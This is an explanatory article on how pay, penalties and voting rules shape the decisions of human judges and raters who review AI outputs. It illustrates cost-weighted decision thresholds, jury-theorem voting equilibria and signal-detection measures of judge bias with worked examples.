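# Giving human judges of AI outputs the same stakes in being right or wrong

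## What it means for judges to have the same stakes

Organisations that build or use AI systems employ people to evaluate their outputs. Some compare draft answers so that developers can train a model on the comparisons. Others approve or block a single output before it reaches a customer or patient. The word *judge* covers all of them. A *rater* is a judge paid to label training or test data, and a *panel* is several judges whose reports are combined into one decision or label. A judge can err by flagging an acceptable output (a false alarm) or by approving one that is wrong or harmful (a miss). A judge's stakes are everything he or she gains or loses from each combination of report and truth, including money, effort and reputation.

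Suppose an AI system drafts a reply to a patient who has asked whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Three pharmacists, Ana, Ben and Chloe, check the draft before it goes out. They have the same training, consult the same references and all put the chance that the reply contains a fault at 0.3. Ana loses €1 of her bonus whether she flags a sound reply (a false alarm) or approves a faulty one (a miss). Ben loses €1 for a false alarm and €4 for a miss, because his hospital is stricter about missed errors. Chloe loses €4 for a false alarm and €1 for a miss, because her team has to get replies out quickly. Ben flags the reply, while Ana and Chloe approve it. All three have reasoned soundly, because each has picked the report with the smaller expected loss.

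### The payoff table and the decision threshold

Every judgement of this kind ends in one of four outcomes.

| | Output is acceptable | Output is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge approves** | Correct approval: no loss | Miss: lose C(miss) |
| **Judge flags** | False alarm: lose C(false alarm) | Correct flag: no loss |

Let *p* be the judge's probability that the output is faulty. Approving costs *p* × C(miss) on average, and flagging costs (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Flagging is at least as good as approving when the second amount is no larger than the first, which rearranges to

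*p* ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. For the three pharmacists, with *p* = 0.3, it works out as follows.

| Judge | C(false alarm) : C(miss) | Threshold | Expected loss if approving | Expected loss if flagging | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | €0.30 | €0.70 | Approve |
| Ben | 1 : 4 | 0.2 | €1.20 | €0.70 | Flag |
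| Chloe | 4 : 1 | 0.8 | €0.30 | €2.80 | Approve |

All three approve when the chance of a fault is below 0.2, and all three flag once it reaches 0.8. From 0.2 Ben flags, and from 0.5 Ana does too, so a majority vote follows Ana's threshold of 0.5. If a judge with Chloe's threshold replaced Ana, the majority threshold would rise to 0.8, even though the panel would know no more or less about medicines. In the terms used in later sections, the three judges have the same sensitivity but different criteria.

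The formula also covers schemes that reward correct reports. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version, in which C(false alarm) is the difference in payoff between a correct approval and a false alarm, and C(miss) is the difference between a correct flag and a miss. A bounty therefore works like a penalty. A judge who earns €3 for each fault caught and loses €1 for each fault missed has a miss cost of €4, the same as Ben's. The costs need not be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. His example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate has the same structure as Ben's decision to flag a reply that is probably fine.

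Elkan also points out that adding the same amount to all four cells of the table, or multiplying all four by the same positive number, leaves every decision unchanged. A well-paid judge and a badly paid one will therefore share a threshold as long as the gaps in their tables match. So will two judges if one's bonuses and penalties are all ten times larger than the other's. Their stakes still differ, because the first judge has ten times as much depending on each answer and gains correspondingly more from careful checking. Judges have identical stakes only if they all face the same gains and losses for the same combination of report and truth, which is a stricter condition than sharing a threshold.

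The entries in a cost table need to be measured from the same starting point. Elkan criticises the table supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, which charges the bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing otherwise. The 5 is an actual loss, but the 1 is forgone profit, since refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged. With one applicant in each of the table's four cells, the bank earns 1 from the borrower who repays and loses 5 on the one who defaults, ending at −4. With four borrowers who all repay, it ends at +4. The true difference is 8, but the table gives 6. The threshold for refusing a loan is a one-sixth chance of default under either accounting, because both give the same difference between lending and refusing for each type of applicant. But the table's totals are wrong, which matters to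 anyone adding up what each judge on a panel stood to earn.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to donated kidneys, where the choice is whether to keep an organ in the standard allocation sequence or route it outside. Wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence counts as a loss of 1, wrongly moving it counts as a loss of β, and the threshold for keeping it is 1/(1 + β). The main results use β = 0.5, so the threshold is two thirds. Across the study's full range of β, from 0.1 to 9, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.1. Kidney data alone cannot determine the right value of β, because someone has to decide how bad each error is.

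### Different costs, different beliefs and distorted reports

A judge with unusual costs can be hard to tell apart from one with unusual beliefs about how common faults are. In *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, Li, Rosen and Suen model two committee members who each hold private evidence. Costs and prior beliefs affect a member's decisions only through one ratio, the relative cost of the two errors multiplied by the member's prior odds. Suppose one judge has Chloe's costs and thinks beforehand that half of all replies are faulty, while another has Ana's equal costs and thinks that one in five is. Both will flag a reply only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a faulty reply as from a sound one. Their reports will match on every item, but the first judge needs a different bonus scheme, while the second may only need to know the actual fault rate.

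Li and colleagues use "disagreement zone" to mean the range of evidence on which one member prefers to accept and the other to reject. They prove that when the ratios differ, members will not report their evidence truthfully under any fixed rule that responds to each small change in the reports. The member who leans towards acceptance gains by overstating the case for it, and the other by understating it. Unequal stakes can therefore distort the information a panel collects as well as its votes. In the pharmacists' case, if the panel averaged their stated probabilities, Ben would have a reason to say 0.6 when he believes 0.3.

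### Equal pay, identical stakes and a common reward

Paying everyone the same amount doesn't solve the problem, because a flat payment doesn't depend on whether a judge is right. Flat payments are common. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 papers that described their payments, 41 mentioned a base payment and no bonus. One of the studies gave every participant $2.50.

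Under such a scheme, all four cells of the payoff table contain the same $2.50. Both gaps are zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the pay gives a judge no reason to prefer one report over the other. The choice then depends on whatever else differs between the cells. If a flag requires a written explanation and an approval takes one click, approving is less work. Two workers on the same wage also have different stakes if one fears removal from the platform after a complaint and the other does not.

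A common reward is a single payoff that depends on the panel's joint decision and goes to every member. Li and Suzuki (2015) used one in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, an experiment with 228 participants. One person in each group of six proposed an answer to a maths or logic problem, and the other five voted separately to approve or reject it. Each voter received €5 if the group approved a correct answer or rejected an incorrect one, and €2 otherwise. Either error reduced each voter's payoff by €3, so all five shared a threshold of 0.5 for the group's decision.

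Suppose the proposed answer is wrong, the majority decides, and three voters reject it while two approve. The table compares Li and Suzuki's reward with two invented alternatives. One pays every voter a flat €4, and the other pays each voter the same €5 or €2, depending on whether that voter's own vote was right.

| Scheme | The three who reject | The two who approve | If one of the three had approved instead |
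|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | €4 each | €4 each | Everyone still gets €4 |
| Identical stakes, own vote | €5 each | €2 each | The two who reject get €5, the three who approve get €2 |
| Common reward | €5 each | €5 each | Everyone gets €2 |

A judge who is right but outvoted still earns the full amount if paid for their own vote, but shares the group's loss if all members receive a common reward based on the group's decision. A careless judge on a good panel also shares its gains under the common reward. The common reward gives all members the same monetary stakes in the decision, but it doesn't address private harms such as getting a reputation for being difficult. How members vote under it depends on the voting rule, which is covered by the theory of voting with common interests.

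### Shared stakes need not be symmetric

Judges can have the same stakes as each other whether the penalties for the two kinds of error are equal or deliberately unequal. A hospital that considers a dangerous reply four times as bad as a needless delay would want all three pharmacists to have Ben's table.

Agreement among judges is therefore not enough. Suppose the hospital has this 1:4 view while all three pharmacists have Ana's 1:1 bonus scheme. Given 1,000 replies that each have a 0.3 chance of a fault, all three will approve every reply. They will miss about 300 faults, and at 4 units each the hospital loses about 1,200 units. Flagging every reply would have produced about 700 false alarms at 1 unit each, a loss of about 700 units. The extra loss of about 500 units comes from the difference between the pharmacists' stakes and the hospital's, which no measure of agreement among the pharmacists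 would reveal.

How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm can determine what information a judge should see. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI overseers, language models that check the work of other models. It compared overseers that saw only the finished work with overseers that also saw a detailed record of how the worker model had produced it. With the record, the share of flawed work they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but false alarms on correct work rose from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so total errors rise from 202 to 300. The record is therefore worth supplying only if a miss is more than about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. These error rates may not carry over to human judges, but the same calculation applies to them.

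### Where human judgements enter AI systems

The largest use of paid raters is in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

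In the standard reward model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the answers' hidden quality scores. If two thirds of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. That gap is the same whether the raters thought A was better or had more to lose by choosing B. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes developers combining the rankings when several raters rank the same output, so these raters form a panel even if they never meet.

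Such a panel can be small. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who produced the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. They acknowledged that this procedure trains the model to match the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparisons are still one of the two main forms of supervision where no program can check the answer. The other is the rubric, a written list of criteria that someone uses to mark an output.

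Other panels oversee systems already in use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the European AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk applications. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes experts who evaluate single outputs among the overseers, and it treats error detection as both identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override the system. The payoff table affects the decision to override, while identifying a fault depends mostly on skill and attention.

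Organisations have two standard tools for giving judges a reason to answer well. One is the gold item, a test item with a known answer, mixed unannounced into the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays raters a base amount plus a bonus if their answers to the gold items pass a statistical test. The contract is useful because the company wants valuable data for its wages, while raters want pay for as little effort as possible, and the company cannot observe their effort directly. The analysis favours gold items whose answers are highly certain and whose format resembles the rest of the work. Highly certain answers are hard to find in language tasks, where people can reasonably prefer different answers.

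The other tool is a scoring rule, which pays judges based on the probability they state and what turns out to be true. The rule is proper if judges' expected payment is highest when they report their true beliefs. A scheme is incentive-compatible if honest reporting serves the judge's own interest. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all report 0.3 under such a scheme, the hospital can apply its own threshold, and their private thresholds no longer affect the decision.

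AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, treats designing these rating arrangements as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. It lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and cognitive biases among the reasons people make systematic errors. Unequal stakes should also be on that list, although unlike most human biases they are largely caused by the organisation itself.

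### Four sources of difference

Pay creates unequal stakes whenever one verdict pays more per hour than the other. If justifying a flag takes five minutes and approving an output takes ten seconds, a rater paid per output loses income with every flag, while one paid by the hour does not.

Choosing which judgments to score has the same effect. If all the gold items in a rater's queue are faulty outputs, then of the two errors, only a miss can endanger the bonus. C(false alarm) is then zero in terms of the bonus, so the threshold is zero and the rater does best by flagging everything.

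Career consequences matter most for expert panels and in-house reviewers, whose pay may not depend on what they report. A reviewer whose next promotion depends on a product launch has a lot to lose from a false alarm, while one who would have to answer for an incident has a lot to lose from a miss.

Instructions affect judges' stakes even without payment. "Flag when in doubt" sets a lower threshold for flagging than "flag only clear violations", and a vague guideline leaves each judge to guess which the organisation meant.

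## Setting one cost for each error and deciding where to apply it

The three pharmacists had consulted the same references and held the same belief, so a vote among them could add no information about the reply. Most organisations, though, set up a panel because each judge notices things the others overlook, and pooling those observations should lead to a better decision. Identical stakes help because judges who want the same result have no motive to slant their reports. But the panel can still vote badly if its voting rule doesn't suit the costs of the two errors, or if the rule already accounts for those costs and each judge allows for them again.

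### Condorcet's theorem and honest voting

The theory of such panels begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies when an odd number of judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent. Condorcet showed that the majority is then right more often than any single judge, and that its accuracy rises as the panel grows, approaching certainty in very large panels. If each judge is right two times in three, the majority is right 74% of the time in a panel of 3 and 88% of the time in a panel of 11.

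Real judges rarely make independent errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replaced the theorem with a more modest one, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. If every pharmacist relies on a reference book that is wrong about one reply in ten, no panel of them will be right more than 90% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) also argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension. Shared training, for instance, can make judges more accurate while making their remaining mistakes more alike. The 88% figure for 11 judges is therefore best read as optimistic.

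*Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) lists two further assumptions behind the theorem: voters share one objective, and each votes according to their own evidence. A common reward can supply the shared objective, but voters who share it may still not vote honestly. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) shows this with a model in which honest voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could gain by changing only their own strategy.

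An "honest" vote can mean two things. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, call a vote informative if it follows the voter's private evidence, and sincere if it is the vote they would cast if they alone decided. When one error costs more than the other, a judge may have to choose between an informative vote and a sincere one.

### An example with 11 judges

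Suppose good and bad outputs are equally likely. Eleven judges each check the output independently and get a signal, "looks sound" or "looks faulty", that is right two times in three. A miss costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1. The judges all receive the same reward.

The decision threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. A judge whose signal indicates that an output is sound still puts the chance of a fault at one third, which is above the threshold. A judge deciding alone would therefore flag every output, whatever the signal. If all 11 judges vote that way, the panel never misses a fault but raises a false alarm on every good output. Half the outputs are good, so the expected loss is 0.50 per output.

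The panel does much better if everyone votes according to their signal. The result then depends on how many approvals the organisation requires.

| Approvals required | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs flagged | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 (majority) | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0.24 |
| 7 of 11 | 3.9% | 28.9% | 0.20 |
| 8 of 11 | 0.9% | 52.7% | 0.28 |
| 11 of 11 | under 0.001% | 98.8% | 0.49 |

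Seven is the best requirement because it matches what one person would do after seeing all 11 signals. Each sound signal halves the odds of a fault, and each faulty signal doubles them. With six sound signals and five faulty ones, the chance of a fault is one third, so flagging is better. With seven sound signals and four faulty ones, it is one ninth, so approving is better. No voting rule or strategy can reduce the loss below 0.20, because none can use information beyond the 11 signals.

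Whether judges who care only about the common reward would vote this way depends on the voting rule, because a single vote matters only when it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the panel's decision. Under majority rule, that happens when the other ten judges split five to five. If those ten vote according to their signals, their evidence cancels out, so a judge with a sound signal is back to a chance of one third and should flag. Under the 7-vote rule, a vote is pivotal when six others have approved and four have flagged, which is already evidence that the output is sound.

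| Approvals required | Other ten votes when one vote is pivotal | Chance of a fault after a sound signal | Chance of a fault after a faulty signal | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 approve, 5 flag | 0.33 | 0.67 | Flag either way |
| 7 | 6 approve, 4 flag | 0.11 | 0.33 | Follow the signal |
| 8 | 7 approve, 3 flag | 0.03 | 0.11 | Approve either way |

Signal voting is therefore an equilibrium under the 7-vote rule but not under majority rule, even though the judges have identical stakes in both cases.

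The same problem can arise when the two errors cost the same. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) gives an example that carries over to checking outputs. Suppose judges see something suspicious in 90% of faulty outputs but also in 40% of sound ones. If a large panel votes on these signals, the majority will nearly always be right. But a five-to-five split among ten other judges is about 135 times as likely for a sound output as for a faulty one. A judge who reasons that their vote matters only when the others are tied would therefore approve the output even after seeing something suspicious.

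### Why the best way of voting is an equilibrium

Andrew McLennan proved a more encouraging general result in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents* (1998). In a common-interest game, where all players receive the same payoff, the best available strategy profile (a strategy for each player) is always an equilibrium. If one player could gain by deviating from that profile, the deviation would raise everyone's payoff, so the original profile couldn't have been the best.

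Under majority rule, the 11 judges do best when one flags everything and the other ten follow their signals, so that approval takes six of ten informative votes. This lowers the expected loss from 0.244 to 0.221. If the judges can't arrange this and must all use the same strategy, they do best when each flags about 6% of the outputs that look sound to them, for a loss of 0.237. Strategic voting therefore offsets some of the damage from a badly chosen rule, but the panel still does worse than the 0.202 it could get with the 7-vote rule.

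McLennan cautions that worse equilibria may exist alongside the best one. If the other ten judges approve everything, one judge's vote changes nothing, so that judge has no reason to vote differently. Under the 7-vote rule, universal approval is therefore an equilibrium, with an expected loss of 1.50, and so is universal flagging, with an expected loss of 0.50. Judges can't learn from a common reward which equilibrium the others are playing.

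Han and colleagues (2023) show that coordination helps voters reach the informed majority decision, the one most of them would want if they knew the facts. In their model, voters can change strategy together before seeing their evidence. As the number of voters grows, every approximate equilibrium that also withstands such group changes leads to this decision with a probability approaching 1. An organisation can get some of the same benefit by announcing the intended strategy. It could tell the judges to vote as their own evidence points and explain that the 7-vote rule already allows for misses being the worse error.

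### Put the cost ratio in the rule

A pharmacist who alone approves or blocks a reply should use the hospital's cost ratio, because their report is the decision. When several judges vote on private evidence, the ratio should determine how many approvals the panel needs. If each judge also applies it to their own vote, the panel counts the cost of a miss twice. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that, for a panel of fixed size, usually no single number of required votes is best for every purpose, and the choice depends on the trade-off between the two errors.

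This affects how judges should be paid. Suppose the organisation pays each of the 11 judges for their own vote and penalises misses three times as heavily as false alarms. The judges then have identical stakes that match the organisation's view of the two errors, but they will all flag everything. If the organisation instead penalises both errors equally and requires seven approvals, each judge does best by following the signal, whatever the others do. The expected loss falls from 0.50 to 0.20, and judges don't have to consider when their votes would be pivotal.

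Equal penalties work in this example because half the outputs are faulty. If only 5% were, a faulty signal would raise the chance of a fault to only 9.5%, and a judge under equal penalties would approve everything. To make judges follow their signals, the penalty for a miss would have to be between 9.5 and 38 times the penalty for a false alarm. If the organisation's own cost ratio stayed at 3:1, the best number of approvals for the panel to require would fall from seven to five. The organisation therefore needs an estimate of the fault rate before it sets the penalties or the voting rule. A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show how strong a judge's evidence is, which is one reason to collect probabilities instead.

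### Requiring everyone to approve

An organisation that fears misses might require unanimous approval. In 1998, Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed the equivalent rule for criminal trials, under which a jury convicts only if every juror votes guilty. The rule is meant to protect innocent defendants, but a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can reason that their vote matters only if everyone else has voted guilty, in which case the others' evidence may outweigh their own.

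In *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, Çelebi and Penczynski consider jurors whose signals are right two times in three. If two jurors follow their signals and both vote guilty, the chance of guilt is 80% before the third juror considers their own signal, and 67% if that signal points to innocence. If six other jurors do the same, the chance of guilt is 97% even when the last juror's signal points to innocence. A juror who needs only a better-than-even chance of guilt would vote to convict in both cases. If everyone reasoned this way and always voted guilty, the votes would carry no information. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium, jurors whose signals point to innocence therefore vote guilty only some of the time.

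In the corresponding equilibrium under unanimity, each of the 11 judges approves 58% of the outputs that look faulty to them. The panel approves 2.6% of bad outputs, compared with almost none under signal voting, and still flags 81% of good ones. Adding judges doesn't help, because misses settle at about 2.8% and false alarms at about 83% as the panel grows. A rule that requires a fixed proportion of approvals does better, since the right proportion drives both error rates towards zero in large panels. Di Tillio and colleagues attribute unanimity's weakness to its dependence on the few most doubtful jurors. Large juries can overcome this only if a single juror's evidence of innocence can be arbitrarily strong.

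Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether people vote this way with 96 participants at the University of Mannheim. Each pair of participants acted as one juror, guessed which of two urns a ball had come from, and sent each other messages explaining their reasoning. Under a unanimity rule, a correct guess paid €2 and a wrong one 20 cents. Research assistants judged that about half the classified messages showed sincere reasoning, 29% showed strategic reasoning, and 21% showed none. On average, participants reasoned less deeply in juries of six than in juries of three. In one version with six jurors, equilibrium theory predicted that juries would wrongly convict 21% of the time, but they did so only 2% of the time. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a higher threshold of reasonable doubt, and also found strategic voting to be less common than Feddersen and Pesendorfer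 predicted.

These results weaken the case that unanimity leads to many misses in practice. But unanimity is still a poor rule for the 11-judge panel, where judges who honestly follow their signals flag nearly every good output. The 7-vote rule works for both honest and strategic judges, because under it following the signal is also the best strategic choice.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. In those equilibria, unanimity has the lowest probability of error of any voting rule. A mistrial resembles sending a split case to a new panel, so an organisation that can repeat reviews has a better reason to require unanimity than one that treats every split vote as a flag.

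### When judges' costs differ

Talking before a vote helps people pool evidence, and identical stakes make it much more useful. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, review a model by Coughlan in which members hold a non-binding straw poll before voting. Members with identical preferences can reveal all their information under any voting rule, but no rule produces full disclosure if everyone knows that their preferences differ. Austen-Smith and Feddersen later found examples in which members who were unsure of one another's preferences could share all their information under majority rule, though not under unanimity.

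Unequal costs also change how judges vote. In the model that Li and Suen describe, a member who leans towards one decision will vote for it on weaker evidence if a colleague becomes more biased against it. If Ben became stricter about missed errors, Chloe would approve more readily to compensate, even though her own costs hadn't changed. Restricting members to simple votes limits how much they can exaggerate, but loses detail about how strong their evidence is. The smaller the conflict between members, the more detail they can credibly share.

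A mixed panel can still be useful. In Li and Suen's model, each member prefers the committee's decision to deciding alone on their own evidence. Li and Suen also find that people who delegate a decision should choose members less partisan than themselves, because such members pool information better. Many decision-makers would accept a committee of two people with strong, opposite biases, but its expertise would be worth little to them.

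Ben and Chloe agree once the evidence is strong enough, but some groups want opposite outcomes even when the facts are certain. Deng and colleagues give the example of a housing tax that might raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax only if it raises rents, and tenants only if it lowers them. Each group would like to know the truth, but the minority gains by keeping the majority from finding out. Deng and colleagues prove that when the two groups are close enough in size and can coordinate freely, no reasonable mechanism has an equilibrium that delivers the informed majority decision. Han and colleagues (2025) find that if coordination is limited so that no coalition exceeds a certain share of the voters, even a bare majority can get its informed choice in a stable outcome.

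The second result probably fits paid raters better, since they often work separately and may never meet. But better voting rules can't fully solve this kind of conflict, so organisations need to know whether their judges disagree about the facts or about what they want.

### Disagreement worth keeping

A good objection to giving all judges one cost ratio is that disagreement over values is information. Suppose 11 raters review a chatbot's joke about a religion. Seven find it acceptable, and the four who find it offensive are the only raters who belong to that religion. A developer who records only the majority's verdict loses the panel's most useful information. Training all the raters to apply one standard of offence would hide that information even more thoroughly, because the four might stop reporting their reaction at all.

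Identical stakes make sense for questions with a correct answer, such as whether the joke repeats a false claim about the religion's followers. The organisation can set a cost for each way of getting that answer wrong. Whether the joke offends a particular rater depends on the rater, so an unusual answer isn't an error. The developer should keep the whole distribution of answers and record which groups gave them. Whether the product should allow the joke is a policy decision. Both kinds of answer can inform that decision, but a majority of hired raters has no special authority to make it.

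An organisation can in principle collect the two kinds of answer separately. Deng and colleagues describe a mechanism by Schoenebeck and Tao that uses a simple questionnaire to ask voters for their information and their preferences, and then reaches the informed majority decision with high probability. In practice the two can be hard to separate, since a word like "harmful" combines a prediction with a value judgement. A judge's view of the costs may also rest on knowledge that the organisation lacks. For example, a pharmacist who is unusually worried about a missed drug interaction may know that most people who ask about those medicines are elderly. The organisation should ask for such reasons and revise its costs if the reasons are sound.

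The cost ratio is a value judgement, but people who disagree about it can still support the same rule. For the 11-judge panel with equally common good and bad outputs, requiring seven approvals is best whenever a miss is between two and eight times as bad as a false alarm, so someone who puts the ratio at 3 and someone who puts it at 7 can both support that rule. Someone who puts it at 10 would want eight approvals, and whoever is responsible for the panel has to settle that difference before the judges start work.

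## Measuring how far judges lean towards approving or flagging

Someone who takes over an existing panel rarely knows how its judges weigh wrong flags against wrong approvals. The instructions may set one weighting while pay and workload push towards another. To find out, the organisation can list what each judge gains or loses from each outcome, give the judges items with known answers, and calculate how readily each judge flags. If the judges differ, an experiment with payoffs can show whether unequal stakes are the reason.

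### Listing what follows each outcome

The list should cover what happens to a judge after a correct approval, a miss, a false alarm and a correct flag. That includes pay, rework, complaints, praise and the risk of losing access to future work. Recent cases are a better guide than written policy. Each role needs its own list. Here is an invented example for two people who check the same chatbot's replies.

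| Outcome | Contract rater, paid per reply | Staff pharmacist, on a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | Moves straight to the next reply | Nothing happens |
| Miss | Loses €2 if the reply was a gold item | Has to explain the error at an incident review |
| False alarm | Spends four unpaid minutes writing a reason, and loses €2 if the reply was a gold item | Gets a complaint from the team waiting for the reply |
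| Correct flag | Spends four unpaid minutes writing a reason | Gets thanked by the safety team |

Suppose the rater could earn €1 in those four minutes, and one reply in 20 is a gold item. A miss then costs the rater €0.10 on average, while flagging a faulty reply costs €1 in lost earnings. The rater is better off approving a reply even when it is certainly faulty. Each consequence therefore has to be weighted by how often it occurs, since some errors are never discovered. If judges can also abstain, the list needs two more rows.

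Extra work can change what judges report. In a randomised experiment described in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that they believed an AI system had extracted from company reports. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. A performance bonus had no consistent effect.

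### Testing judges with known answers

The list shows whether a judge's stakes favour approving or flagging, but not how strongly the judge responds to them. To measure that, the organisation mixes gold items into the work. It needs both acceptable and faulty ones, because a judge who flags everything would get a perfect score if all the gold items were faulty. The hit rate is the share of faulty gold items that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable gold items that the judge flags.

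All judges should get the same gold items, or random draws from the same pool. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's scores on work-like tests depend heavily on which tasks they get. It also warns that an item stops measuring what it did once it circulates among test-takers, so the pool needs regular replacement.

Asking judges what fault they found also helps, since a suspicious judge can flag a faulty output for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* applied this check to its AI overseers and found that they named the actual fault in 98% of their correct rejections. Letting human judges pick the fault type from a list with one click would keep flagging from being much more work than approving.

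### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a judge's skill from their readiness to flag. It assumes that each output looks suspicious to the judge to some degree, and that the judge flags any output whose suspiciousness exceeds a cutoff. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some acceptable outputs look more suspicious than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspiciousness of faulty and acceptable outputs, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the cutoff lies above the midpoint between those averages. The judge leans towards flagging if *c* is negative and towards approving if it is positive.

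If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

*d′* = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. Here are the results for two judges.

| Judge | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.28 | −0.52 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
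| B | 70% | 10% | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.81 | +0.38 |

The judges are equally good at telling faulty outputs from acceptable ones, but A flags much more readily. If half the gold items are faulty, both judges are right 80% of the time, so an accuracy score would not show the difference. Over 1,000 such outputs, A would miss 50 faults and raise 150 false alarms, while B would miss 150 faults and raise 50 false alarms. If an organisation considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors are as bad as 350 false alarms and B's are as bad as 650.

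The formulas assume that impressions follow a normal curve and vary equally for both kinds of output. If they don't, moving the cutoff can change *d′* as well. The formulas also give no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. A standard correction, which *Beyond Accuracy* also uses, adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items. A judge who flags all 60 faulty items then gets a hit rate of 60.5/61, or 99.2%.

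Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection to people who oversee AI, covering both inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, and distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available to overseers from whether overseers can notice them. A low *d′* may therefore mean that the cues a judge needs are not on the screen.

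### What a criterion implies about stakes

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the criterion that earns a judge the most. In the terms used here, it is

*c* = ln[(share acceptable / share faulty) × (C(false alarm) / C(miss))] / *d′*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half the outputs are faulty and both judges know it, A is acting as if a miss were about twice as bad as a false alarm, and B as if it were half as bad.

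The real difference in stakes could be larger, because people tend to adjust their cutoffs too little. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calls this "sluggish beta" and reports that it also occurs when a machine helps people decide. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested shifts in expectations, rewards and confidence on about 200 people per condition. People moved their cutoffs in every condition, but never as far as the optimum. If A and B each moved only half as far as they should have, their real cost ratios would be about 1:4 and 4:1, the same as for Ben and Chloe, the pharmacists with opposite costs.

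In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) dispute that people are sluggish in responding to payoffs. They found that people maximised expected reward once the analysis allowed for the fact that doubling a payment doesn't double its value to them. On either view, the formula is a better guide to which way a judge's stakes lean than to their exact size.

### How many gold items each judge needs

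To tell a false alarm rate of 10% from one of 30%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of acceptable gold items per judge is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59.

About 60 acceptable items per judge are therefore enough. Telling 10% from 20% would take nearly 200. With 60 acceptable and 60 unacceptable items, the 95% margin of error for a judge like A is about ±0.27 for *c* and ±0.55 for *d′*. If one item in 20 is gold, each judge must review 2,400 items to produce those 120 results.

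A panel of 11 judges contains 55 pairs, so two or three pairs will appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the judges are identical. The organisation should first test whether the panel as a whole varies more than chance would explain.

When judges score outputs on a scale, the many-facet Rasch model provides a similar measure. As Peh and colleagues describe it, the model estimates each rater's severity together with the difficulty of the items and the ability of the people whose work is rated.

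### Other reasons for a shifted criterion

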